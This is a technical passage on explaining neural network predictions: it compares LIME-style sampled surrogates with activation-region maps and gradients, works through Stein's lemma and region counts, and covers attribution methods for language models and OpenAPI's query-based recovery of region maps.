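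Whether this is a failure depends on how people read the coefficient. If a model's output rises with blood pressure, a patient with low blood pressure gets a lower output than most patients, so a negative coefficient is correct. A patient in the middle bin gets about the same output as the others do on average, so 0 is correct too. But a user who sees a coefficient of 0 will probably conclude that blood pressure is unimportant to the model, which does not follow. The dependence on the number of bins is harder to defend, because we have no reason, based on the patient or the model, to choose four bins over five.

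When the model is not linear, the kernel width can change the sign of a surrogate's coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg found this on a model of wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau found it for the word "came" in a text. The word counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Neither paper offers a principled way to choose the width.

### Removing a feature and changing it slightly

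The region map describes how the model's output changes if x₁ goes up or down a little. It has no feature for whether x₁ is present, whereas most versions of LIME estimate the effect of removing a feature. One could object that the two methods therefore measure different things, and that a disagreement between them shows nothing about either.

For a linear model, though, there is an exact conversion. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficient of an image patch is then the sum over its pixels of

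weight × (pixel value − replacement value)

If the replacement is 0, this is the product of weight and input. Similarly, for a linear model of text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's coefficient is approximately the model's weight for the word multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. We can therefore use a region map to answer questions about presence and absence once we define absence, provided that removing features leaves the input in its region.

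For the network g, the region map at (2, 1) is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value predicts a surrogate coefficient of 4 for both features, but the surrogate's coefficients were −2 and 4. The map predicts an output of −1 for (0, 1), but the network gives 7 because removing x₁ switches on the second neuron. The two explanations differ partly because they measure different quantities, which this multiplication corrects for. They also differ because the surrogate is fitted to copies of the input that lie in different regions, and no conversion removes that difference.

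Narrowing the kernel does not help either. As its width shrinks, the copies with only one feature removed increasingly outweigh those with both removed. The surrogate's coefficients for g then approach −4 and 2, the effects of removing x₁ alone and x₂ alone. They do not approach the region map's 4 and 4, because even the smallest perturbation removes a whole feature.

Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients on real image classifiers. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from the replacement image to the original, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. For the logits of a ReLU network, the averaged gradients are the weights of the region maps along the line. They added up the results within each patch and compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's. The overlap, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on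 either, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For three large networks it was between 0.35 and 0.43, where chance would give about 0.05.

The two methods often highlight the same parts of an image, though less so in larger networks, but Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficients are quite different. They chose to average the gradient along a line because a single gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens when patches disappear.

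Present-or-absent features can also distort an explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape extends over five patches and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/16, although hiding any one of them makes the output 0. This is because most of the sampled copies already lack at least one of the other four patches, so hiding the fifth usually changes nothing. The coefficient is an accurate average over those copies, but it greatly understates the effect of hiding a patch in the original picture. Some behavior cannot be explained by the presence or absence of patches at all, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

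### Surrogates for language models

Sampled surrogates have a clear advantage with language models, which mostly have no activation regions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find which parts of a supplied document led a model to write a given statement. It splits the document into sources, usually sentences, and deletes random subsets of them. For each shortened document, it computes the probability that the model would produce the original response. It then fits a linear model with Lasso and uses each source's coefficient as its score.

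ContextCite fits a linear model to lists of 1s and 0s that record which sentences remain in the document. The fit does not use the language model's token vectors or activations. Its target is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the response. Unlike p, this quantity has no upper or lower limit, which avoids fitting a straight line to a bounded curve. ContextCite does not weight samples by distance. It draws every subset of the sentences with equal probability, so a typical sample lacks about half the document.

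In an example about the weather in Antarctica, a straight line fitted well even over such a wide neighbourhood. The document had 98 sentences, and 32 shortened versions were enough to find the two that mattered. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that responses often depend on only a few sentences, which is why Lasso can work with fewer samples than there are sentences. This is some evidence that a wide neighbourhood can have a simple structure if the features are well chosen.

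*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting each source on its own. ContextCite's scores can differ a lot from leave-one-out scores if sources overlap. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the target is 4 if the model has at least one of them and 0 if it has neither. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. An equally weighted linear fit over all four combinations gives each sentence a coefficient of 2. These coefficients are far more useful than the leave-one-out scores for finding where the answer came from, but they are wrong about what would happen if one sentence were deleted.

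Other researchers have changed the size of the features. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's fit to individual tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) moves LIME from tokens to whole sentences, because deleting single tokens leaves ungrammatical text that the model would rarely see. *LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps the text fluent by having a second language model fill each gap with new text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random deletion. But a word's score then depends partly on what the second model wrote in its place.

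These methods do not need a model's weights, but most of them need the probability of a given response, which a company that sells access to a closed model may not provide. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead uses a smaller open model to compute how likely the closed model's text is after each change to the prompt. The coefficients then describe the smaller model, and they explain the closed one only if both models respond to the prompt in the same way. In *AttriBoT*'s experiments, scores from smaller stand-in models were less faithful to those of the model they replaced, which gives some reason to doubt this.

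## The view that both are one method at different widths

With numerical features, a surrogate can add random noise to each feature and fit a linear model to the outputs, instead of removing parts of the input or comparing bins. If there is little noise, nearly all the samples stay in one activation region, and the fitted model is nearly the region map. With more noise, samples land in other regions and the fitted weights change. On this view, the two explanations differ only in how wide an area around the input they describe. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) treats the plain gradient and LIME as special cases of a single framework. The mathematics supports the view for one kind of surrogate, but LIME's default settings do not produce that kind.

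### From least squares to the mean gradient

The Gaussian surrogate, which Agarwal and colleagues call C-LIME (Continuous LIME), draws samples a from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input x. It fits a linear model to them by ordinary least squares, without bins, penalties or feature selection. All samples have equal weight because the Gaussian already puts more of them near x. The width σ is usually the same for every feature, so the samples' covariance matrix Σ is σ² times the identity, but the result below holds for any invertible Σ.

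With unlimited samples, the fit minimises the average of (w·a + b − f(a))². Setting the derivative with respect to b to 0 gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x, where E stands for the average over the neighbourhood. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), and so

w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Each entry of the vector cov(a, f(a)) is the covariance of one feature with the output, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. If all features have width σ, each weight is its feature's covariance divided by σ².

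Agarwal and colleagues then use Stein's lemma to show that these weights equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood. With one feature, the lemma takes a single integration by parts. The Gaussian density p has the derivative p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ², so

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da

Dividing by σ² leaves the average of f′(a). With more features, the same step works for each feature in turn while the others stay fixed.

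The average gradient was already known as SmoothGrad, which adds noise to an input many times and averages the gradients because single gradients often produce noisy saliency maps. A sampled local surrogate needs only queries to the network, while SmoothGrad needs derivatives, but they converge to the same weights.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this on small networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two explanations grew closer as the number of samples increased, and were nearly identical at about 100 samples. The networks used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the experiment tests the equality with the mean gradient but involves no activation regions.

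### An average over regions

For a ReLU network, the theorem has a direct consequence. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the probabilities that a sample lands in each of the m activation regions, and let w₁, …, wₘ be the weights of their region maps. Then

w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₘwₘ

Inside each region, the gradient is constant and equal to that region's weights. The boundaries are flat and have no volume, so a Gaussian sample lands on one with probability 0. Since there are finitely many regions, the average gradient is the sum of each region's weights multiplied by the probability that a sample lands in that region.

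This result requires f to be continuous. Integrating by parts on each interval between boundaries gives two terms of the form σ²·f(c)·p(c) at each boundary point c, one from the interval on each side, with opposite signs. They cancel if f is continuous. If f jumps up by J at c, they leave J·p(c) after division by σ², and the surrogate's slope is the mean gradient plus this term. A ReLU network is a composition of continuous functions, so it has no jumps.

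Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for functions whose derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average. That condition is too weak. For example, a step function that is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 above it has a derivative of 0 everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad gives 0. At x = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, however, the Gaussian surrogate has a slope of p(1), or about 0.78, where p is the Gaussian sampling density. The two methods give different results for random forests for the same reason.

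The noise also has to be Gaussian. Tan and colleagues offer uniform noise as an alternative, but with uniform noise the mean gradient and the least-squares slope differ. If the samples for the running example are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, 60% fall where the slope is +1 and 40% where it is −1, so the mean gradient is 0.2. The least-squares slope is about 0.30 because it is a weighted average in which slopes near the centre of the interval count for more than their share of the samples.

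Finally, the average applies only to the weights, not the intercepts. The Gaussian surrogate's value at x is the network's average output over the neighbourhood. Averaging the region maps at x generally gives a different number, because it evaluates each map at x instead of at the samples in its own region.

### Three widths at x = 0.9

For the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), the region map gives a slope of +1 at x = 0.9. The surrogate's slope is the probability that a sample lands between 0 and 1, where the network's slope is +1, minus the probability that it lands above 1, where the slope is −1. Samples below 0 contribute nothing because the slope there is 0.

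| Width σ | Chance of x ≤ 0 | Chance of 0 < x ≤ 1 | Chance of x > 1 | Surrogate's slope | Surrogate's value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.023 | +0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.543 | 0.421 | +0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.194 | 0.480 | −0.29 | −0.17 |

The chances come from the normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, the boundary at 1 is 0.2 widths above the input, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 0.2 standard deviations with probability 0.421. (At this width, averaging the three region maps at 0.9 would give about 0.95, not 0.60.)

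The slope changes sign at a width of about 0.73. As the width grows further, the slope approaches −0.5, because half of the samples land far below 0 and half far above 1. The region that contains the input then has almost no influence on the input's explanation.

As σ shrinks, the slope approaches +1. Han and colleagues derive the plain gradient as the limit of the Gaussian surrogate when σ goes to 0. For a ReLU network, the region-weighted average gives this limit directly if the input is not on a boundary, because the probability that a sample falls in the input's own region goes to 1. The closer the input is to a boundary, the narrower the noise has to be. At an input of 0.9, the slope is within 0.01 of the exact one only if σ is below about 0.039.

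The limit is different at x = 1, which lies on a boundary. However small σ is, half of the samples land above 1 and nearly all the others between 0 and 1. The surrogate's slope therefore stays close to 0, although the network's slopes on the two sides are +1 and −1.

A narrow surrogate can reproduce the region map exactly. If all the samples are in one region, the outputs lie on a linear function, and least squares recovers it from one more sample than there are features, as long as the samples do not all lie in a lower-dimensional slice. For example, querying f at 0.85 and 0.9 gives slope 1 and intercept 0. Someone who can only query the model can therefore recover the region map in principle, but would not know where the region ends.

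### Where LIME departs from the identity

LIME bins numerical features by default, so few people who run it get a Gaussian surrogate. Garreau and von Luxburg note that binning loses the obvious link with the gradient. Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, shows that a default explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. No choice of width can make such an explanation converge to the gradient, because the gradient may change within a bin while the explanation stays the same.

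Turning the bins off does not remove the other differences. A ridge penalty of strength λ on the average squared error changes the formula for the weights to

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

as Agarwal and colleagues show, where I is the identity matrix. With equal widths, this multiplies every weight by σ²/(σ² + λ). LIME's default is a penalty of 1 on the total error, which for 5,000 equally weighted samples amounts to λ = 0.0002. At σ = 0.5 this makes no visible difference, but at σ = 0.05 it lowers the slope at x = 0.9 from 0.95 to 0.88. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise found that the default penalty hardly matters unless the kernel is narrow.

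With a narrow kernel, the penalty can have a large effect. Tan and colleagues calculate that, for an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy missing half of its patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty then outweighs the errors and pushes the coefficients towards 0. But this calculation does not describe LIME's default settings. It uses the number of hidden patches as the squared distance, whereas LIME's documentation gives cosine distance as the default for images. With cosine distance, the same copy has a weight of about 0.5.

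Feature selection sets some weights to 0 even though the mean gradient is not 0. When the noise in different features is independent, dropping one feature leaves the other weights unchanged, given enough samples. The selection rule is a bigger problem because it can drop features the model responds to strongly. For tables, LIME shows ten features by default and picks those with the largest product of weight and input value. Without bins, the software applies this rule to standardised values, which measure how far each feature is from its training mean. A feature exactly at its mean has the value 0, so it is among the first to be dropped.

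LIME also explains probabilities in classification. The Gaussian surrogate's weights are still the mean gradient, since the probability is a continuous function of the input. But they no longer average one fixed gradient per region, because softmax makes the gradient vary within a region. A user can explain a logit by running the software in regression mode. In classification mode, *lime tabular* issues a warning when the outputs do not add up to 1.

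### The effective centre

The remaining difference is where the samples come from. Even without bins, LIME by default draws numerical samples around the training mean and uses the kernel to give more weight to those near the input. Tan and colleagues prove that weighting samples is equivalent to drawing them from a different distribution, whose density is the original density multiplied by the weights.

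Let μ be the training mean, ξ the explained input, σ the standard deviation of the samples and ν the kernel width. For each feature, the product of density and weight is proportional to

exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − (a − ξ)²/(2ν²))

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian curve. Its centre and width are

centre = (ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²)

width = νσ / √(ν² + σ²)

Garreau and von Luxburg use this effective centre in their first analysis of LIME. For unbinned features, the surrogate's weights are therefore the mean gradient around the centre, and the input affects them only by shifting the centre.

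That pull is weak by default. The software standardises the features, so σ = 1, and sets ν to 0.75·√d for d features. With 100 features, ν² is 56.25, so the centre is 56.25/57.25, or about 98%, of the way from the input to the training mean. The figure is 85% with 10 features and 36% with one. The width with 100 features is 0.99, so the kernel hardly narrows the neighbourhood either.

Because the default kernel width grows with d, columns that a model ignores can change its explanation. Suppose the training values of x for the network f are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x = 0.2, the network's slope is +1. If x is the only column, the effective centre is 0.49 and the surrogate's slope is about +0.78. Adding 99 columns that the model ignores moves the centre to 0.99 and reduces the surrogate's slope to about −0.02. At x = 1.8, the network's slope is −1 and the surrogate's slope with 100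 columns is about −0.06, so the two inputs get almost the same explanation even though the network responds to x in opposite ways.

Users can centre the samples on the input instead, so that the effective centre is ξ. The neighbourhood is still about one standard deviation wide by default, and narrowing it with the kernel works badly. With ten features and a kernel width of 0.1, the average weight of a sample is about 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the input itself, 5,000 samples then have a total weight of less than a millionth, against a ridge penalty of 1, so the surrogate's coefficients shrink towards 0. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem for images, and here the software's own distance causes it. They solve it by drawing the samples from a narrow distribution and giving each a weight of 1.

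### Eight methods under one definition

Han and colleagues extend the idea of a common method well beyond the Gaussian surrogate. They call the method defined in the first section local function approximation. It means choosing the simple model with the smallest average error, or loss, over a neighbourhood. A loss is valid if its average is 0 exactly when the simple model and the network agree on every perturbed input.

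Besides squared error, they use a gradient-matching loss, the squared difference between the two models' gradients. This loss ignores constants, so it is zero between y = x and y = x + 5. For a linear model, the weights that minimise it are the average of the network's gradients. These can differ from the least-squares weights. In the first section's neighbourhood of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4, the slopes of f are +1, +1 and −1, so gradient matching gives 1/3, whereas least squares gave 0.2. With Gaussian noise, however, the two losses give the same weights.

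The framework covers eight methods, all with linear surrogates. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a total among players. Occlusion measures how much the output changes when one feature is removed. The last column below gives each method's result for f at x = 1.5, with σ = 0.5 where a method needs a width and 0 as the value of a removed feature.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss | Weight at x = 1.5 |
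|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | squared error | −0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | gradient matching | −0.68 |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, σ → 0 | gradient matching | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching | +0.5 |
| Gradient × input | input multiplied by a number approaching 1 | gradient matching | −1.5 |
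| LIME | random features removed, exponential weights | squared error | +0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | random features removed, Shapley weights | squared error | +0.5 |
| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | squared error | +0.5 |

Only the first three methods are the same method at different widths. LIME also has a kernel width, but narrowing it does not lead to the region map, as in the earlier example of the network g.

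Han and colleagues recognise this division and argue that fitting a surrogate on 0/1 features to a model with numerical inputs is not true function approximation, because the two functions have different inputs. They propose a test, called model recovery, in which the explanation should reproduce the network if the network is itself a simple model of the allowed kind. For the linear model 3x at x = 1.5, the first three methods give 3, the weight, and the other five give 4.5, the weight times the input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend, for continuous data, the methods that add noise.

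The test is reasonable for someone who wants slopes but less convincing as a general guide, since 4.5 is the right answer to how much the output would fall if x were 0. The framework also fits some methods only loosely. For Occlusion, the surrogate has to match the change in the output instead of the output itself, so it does not quite approximate the network.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also use the framework to prove the result mentioned in the first section, that no linear explanation of a non-linear network fits every neighbourhood well.

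They first measure the distance d between the network and the class of simple models. Each simple model has a largest loss over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these values. (Here d is not the number of features.) For f on the inputs from 0 to 2, with squared error, the best line is the constant 0.5. Its largest error is 0.5, at 0, 1 and 2, so d = 0.25.

The theorem then states that any explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a largest loss of at least d over some other neighbourhood. In the proof, this other neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation does worst. The largest loss on this line is the explanation's worst loss anywhere, which is at least d because d is the lowest worst-case loss that any simple model achieves.

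Between 0 and 2, the error of the region map at 0.9, y = x, is largest at x = 2, where the map gives 2 and the network gives 0. The squared error there is 4, far above 0.25. The second neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 2.

The theorem concerns the largest loss, while the framework minimises the average. For a continuous network, drawing the second neighbourhood tightly around the worst input makes the average loss nearly as large as the maximum.

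A more serious limitation is that the second neighbourhood can extend as far from the explained input as necessary. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single explanation that is good enough over every neighbourhood a particular user cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. Their experiments support this, since methods did best on the kind of perturbation they were built for. Specifying the neighbourhood and the loss determines the best explanation by definition.

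## How many regions a sampling neighbourhood covers

A plain least-squares surrogate reproduces the region map if every sample around an input lands in that input's activation region. A surrogate can differ from the region map only because of the bins, penalties and removed features described earlier, or because some samples land in other regions.

The chance that some samples fall in another region depends on the number of samples as well as their spread. For f at x = 0.9, noise of width σ = 0.05 moves a sample past the boundary at 1 with probability 0.023. Two samples both stay in the region about 95% of the time, but the chance that 1,000 samples all stay is about one in ten billion. The few that cross have little effect here, lowering the slope only from 1 to 0.95. In a network with hundreds of inputs and neurons, nearly every sample may fall outside the original region.

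### How far a sample travels

The squared distance between a sample and the input is the sum of the squared changes in all d features. With Gaussian noise, each squared change averages σ², so the sum averages dσ² and the typical distance is σ√d. For a 28-by-28 image, d = 784 and √d = 28, so samples drawn with σ = 0.1 are typically about 2.8 away from the image. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.07, so almost no samples are close to the image.

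It is tempting to compare this 2.8 with the distance to the nearest region boundary, but that exaggerates the problem. Boundaries are flat, so a sample gets closer to one only by moving at right angles to it, and in any single direction a Gaussian sample moves by only about σ, whatever the number of features. If the nearest boundary is at distance r, a sample lands beyond the flat surface that contains it with probability

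Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the formula that gave 0.023 above, with r = 0.1 and σ = 0.05. The number of features does not appear in it. Samples in high dimensions leave their region because many boundaries lie within about σ of the input, and a sample has to stay on the right side of all of them.

### Regions that contain real data

Barua and colleagues counted the regions that training data occupy in small networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The last column below gives the average number of training inputs per occupied region in the three-layer network.

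| Data | Features | 8 neurons | 8 + 4 neurons | 16 + 8 + 4 neurons | Inputs per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 3.4 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 3.2 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 21 |
| Health survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 139 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 1.9 |

The counts rise with depth, but the three-layer networks also have 28 neurons instead of 8, so the table does not show how much of the increase is due to depth alone. The spam network divides its data most finely. Its test emails occupied 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. The largest region held only 4.35% of the test emails.

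Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image, in networks trained on the raw pixels of handwritten digits. Reducing the digits to 128 convolutional features before training lowered the count to between 3,227 and 6,623. The same step did not reliably lower the count for clothing images, which ranged from 4,220 to 8,678 without it and from 6,334 to 6,960 with it.

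A ReLU network can have most of its training data in one region. Chu and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons and a sparsity penalty to distinguish coats from pullovers, and 98% of its training images fell in the same region.

Counts like these are only indirect evidence about sampling. Two digit images can be far apart, so they could occupy different regions even if both regions were large. To know whether a sample stays in the input's region, we need the distance from the input to that region's boundaries.

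### Distances to the nearest boundary

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derive this distance exactly. Inside a region, each neuron's z is an affine function of the input, so the distance to the surface where that neuron switches is

|z| / ‖∇z‖

where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input and ‖∇z‖ is its length. The smallest of these values over all hidden neurons is the distance to the nearest boundary.

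Barua and colleagues' formula agrees with this one only in the first layer, so only their Iris figures for the one-layer network are reliable. In that network, 8 of the 30 test flowers (26.7%) were more than 0.5 standardised units from a boundary. Their rougher figures for two hidden layers were 23.3% and a median distance of 0.145, compared with the 6.7% and 0.109 given earlier for three layers.

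Without bins, LIME's default noise has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. For each of the 22 flowers within 0.5 of a boundary in the one-layer network, at least Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the samples would fall outside the flower's region. So samples would often cross boundaries even in a network with four input features and eight neurons.

Lee and colleagues measured the distances for 10,000 test images of digits, using networks with four fully connected layers. They trained one network normally and others with a penalty that pushes boundaries away from the data. The last column below gives Φ(−r/σ) at the median distance.

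| Training | Accuracy | Regions among 10,000 images | Median distance | Largest distance | Samples beyond nearest boundary at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 49.8% |
| Penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 46% |
| Penalty, different setting | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 38% |

In the ordinary network, about half of the samples fall in other regions because they cross a single boundary. For 5,000 samples to have an even chance of all staying on the near side of that boundary, σ would have to be below about 0.00017 at the median image. Changing one pixel can also be enough to leave the region. At the median image, a change of just over 0.0053 in a certain pixel switches a neuron. That is little more than one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

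*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also reports that regions are small in normally trained networks, and proposes a penalty to enlarge them. The penalty made regions 10 to 30 times wider or more, with little or no loss of accuracy, but the regions are still far too narrow to contain noise of width 0.1.

### From distances to a number of regions

Directly counting the regions in a neighbourhood is rarely possible. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) calls the exact count intractable in high dimensions because the number of combinations grows too fast. It instead counts the neurons whose boundaries cut through a small shape around each training point.

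In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks of several sizes on digits and found that the average distance to the nearest region boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of hidden neurons. Test images and random points gave similar results. For a network with 484 hidden neurons, the size of one discussed below, the nearest boundary would be roughly 0.0008 to 0.0031 away on average.

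If boundaries are equally dense at all nearby distances, an average gap of 0.0031 means about 32 boundaries within 0.1 of the input, and a gap of 0.0008 means about 121. Integrating Φ(−r/σ) over all distances r shows that a Gaussian sample with σ = 0.1 crosses, on average, about 40% as many boundaries as lie within σ. Each sample would therefore differ from the input in the state of about 13 to 48 neurons. Two samples would rarely differ from it in the same set of neurons, so a surrogate fitted to 1,000 samples would average over nearly 1,000 regions.

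This is only an estimate. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distances vary over many orders of magnitude, so some inputs are much farther from a region boundary than the average suggests. But their exact counts also suggest that the number of regions is large. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, they found on the order of 40,000 regions in a square drawn through three images of digits, which is a two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional input space.

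Someone who has the weights can also compute an upper limit on the number of regions around a particular input. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, work out layer by layer how far each neuron's z could move if the input moved by at most a given radius. A neuron whose z cannot reach 0 cannot switch, so if C neurons might switch, the ball of that radius around the input contains at most 2^C regions.

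For f at x = 0.9, the two neurons have z = 0.9 and z = −0.1. With a radius of 0.05, neither can switch, so C = 0 and the ball lies in one region. With a radius of 0.5, the second neuron might switch, and the limit of two regions is exact. With a radius of 1, both might switch, which gives a limit of four, although there are only three regions. The limit doubles with every neuron that might switch, so in large networks it soon becomes too loose to be useful. It is mainly useful for certifying that a small neighbourhood lies in one region.

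The number of regions a neighbourhood covers also depends on how long the network has trained. Zhu and colleagues found that the limit around data points fell during the first few passes through the data and then rose. Hanin and Rolnick's distances fit this pattern, since the nearest boundary first moved away from the inputs and then came closer. With much longer training, the number of regions near the data can drop sharply. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe evidence of this drop in the final phase of training, and they observed similar behaviour in their own experiments. The same width may therefore cover many regions in one network and far fewer in another with the same architecture.

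### OpenAPI: sampling until one region is found

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) uses samples to recover the region map itself. Its method, OpenAPI, sends inputs to the model and reads the returned class probabilities, without needing the weights.

Probabilities are not affine in the input, but the logarithms of their ratios are. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same sum, so this sum cancels when we divide the probability of class c by that of class c′:

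ln(p_c / p_c′) = logit_c − logit_c′ = w·x + b

Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights in the region map, and b is the difference between their intercepts. OpenAPI recovers these differences rather than each class's separate weights, but the prediction depends only on the differences.

With d features, w and b contain d + 1 unknown numbers. Each query gives one equation, so querying the input and d random points near it is enough to solve for them. Cong and colleagues call this the naive method and show why it is unsafe. If f is the logit for "yes" and 0 is the logit for "no", the log-ratio is f itself. If the input is 0.9 and the random point is 1.1, the two equations are 0.9w + b = 0.9 and 1.1w + b = 0.9. The solution is w = 0 and b = 0.9, which is wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

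OpenAPI adds one more random point as a check. There are now d + 2 equations for d + 1 unknowns, and usually no solution satisfies them all unless every point has the same region map. The method works as follows:

1. Draw d + 1 random points from a cube centred on the input, starting with an edge of 1.
2. Query the model at each point and write down the d + 2 equations for each pair of classes.
3. If every system has a solution, return it.
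4. Otherwise halve the edge and draw new points.

For f at x = 0.9, the first cube is the interval from 0.4 to 1.4. Suppose the random points are 0.6 and 1.3, where f is 0.6 and 0.7. The line through the first point and the input is y = x, which gives 1.3 at the second point instead of 0.7, so OpenAPI rejects that line and tries the interval from 0.65 to 1.15. The points 0.7 and 1.1 also fail, because y = x gives 1.1 at the second point and the network gives 0.9. The third interval runs from 0.775 to 1.025. If the points are 0.8 and 0.95, w = 1 and b = 0 satisfy all three equations, and this is the region map. The interval still extends past the boundary at 1, but neither sample fell beyond it.

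Cong and colleagues prove that the d + 2 equations have probability 0 of agreeing when the points have different region maps. If any one point is left out, the other d + 1 equations almost certainly have exactly one solution, because random points almost never lie in a common hyperplane. If the omitted point's region map differs from that solution, its equation agrees with the solution only where two different affine functions are equal. That set is at most a hyperplane, which has no volume, so a random point lands on it with probability 0. If all the equations agree, the omitted point therefore has the same map as the solution with probability 1. The argument works for every point in turn, including the input, provided that the input also comes from a continuous distribution.

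### What the search costs

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. OpenAPI took an average of 10.3 rounds for clothing images and 10.8 for digits, and always fewer than 20. Each round uses 785 new points, so one explanation takes about 8,100 queries for clothing and 8,500 for digits. Each query returns the probabilities of all the classes, so the same queries can be used for every pair of classes. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default for tabular data, which is the same order of magnitude.

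OpenAPI needs many more queries for larger inputs. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 features, so a single round would need 268,204 queries. The time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of features. OpenAPI also requires the probabilities of all the classes it compares, so it does not work on a service that returns only the predicted label.

The number of rounds shows how narrow a neighbourhood has to be to stay in one region. After about 10 halvings, the edge of the cube is between 0.001 and 0.002. (The paper's algorithm starts with an edge of 1, but its text defines the edge as twice that parameter, which would double these sizes.) Random points in such a cube have a standard deviation of 0.0003 to 0.0005 in each pixel. Even if the cube is twice as wide, this spread is more than 100 times narrower than noise with σ = 0.1.

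The points are still about 0.009 to 0.013 from the image, several times the distance to the nearest boundary that Hanin and Rolnick's results imply for a network this size. They stay in the region because most of their displacement from the image is parallel to any given boundary. Comparing σ√d with the distance to the nearest boundary would wrongly predict that they leave.

Cong and colleagues also recorded, for each input, whether any sample fell in a different region. One comparison method estimates slopes by moving a single pixel at a time. With steps of 0.0001, at least one of its samples left the region for 0.5% of clothing images and 1% of digits. None of the samples OpenAPI used to compute its answer left the region. The same step caused no such failures on decision trees with a linear classifier in each leaf, so the right step size also varied between models.

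### Why a tiny neighbourhood is not enough

Using extremely small perturbations instead of searching would nearly always work in exact arithmetic, but computers and online services round their outputs. A slope is the change in output divided by the change in input, so when the inputs are very close together, even a small rounding error has a large effect on the slope.

Suppose a service reports the probability of "yes" to four decimal places. At x = 0.9 it returns 0.7109, and at 0.8999 it also returns 0.7109, so the estimated slope of the log-ratio between these points is 0. At 0.9001 it returns 0.7110, so the estimated slope from 0.9 is about 4.9. The true slope is 1 in both cases. Reporting more digits allows smaller steps, but rounding always limits how small they can be.

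Cong and colleagues give two reasons for the problem. When the model assigns a class a probability very close to 1, a small perturbation changes that probability so little that rounding erases the difference. Points that are very close together also produce nearly identical equations, and solving these magnifies any error in the outputs. In their accuracy tests, errors grew again at the smallest perturbations.

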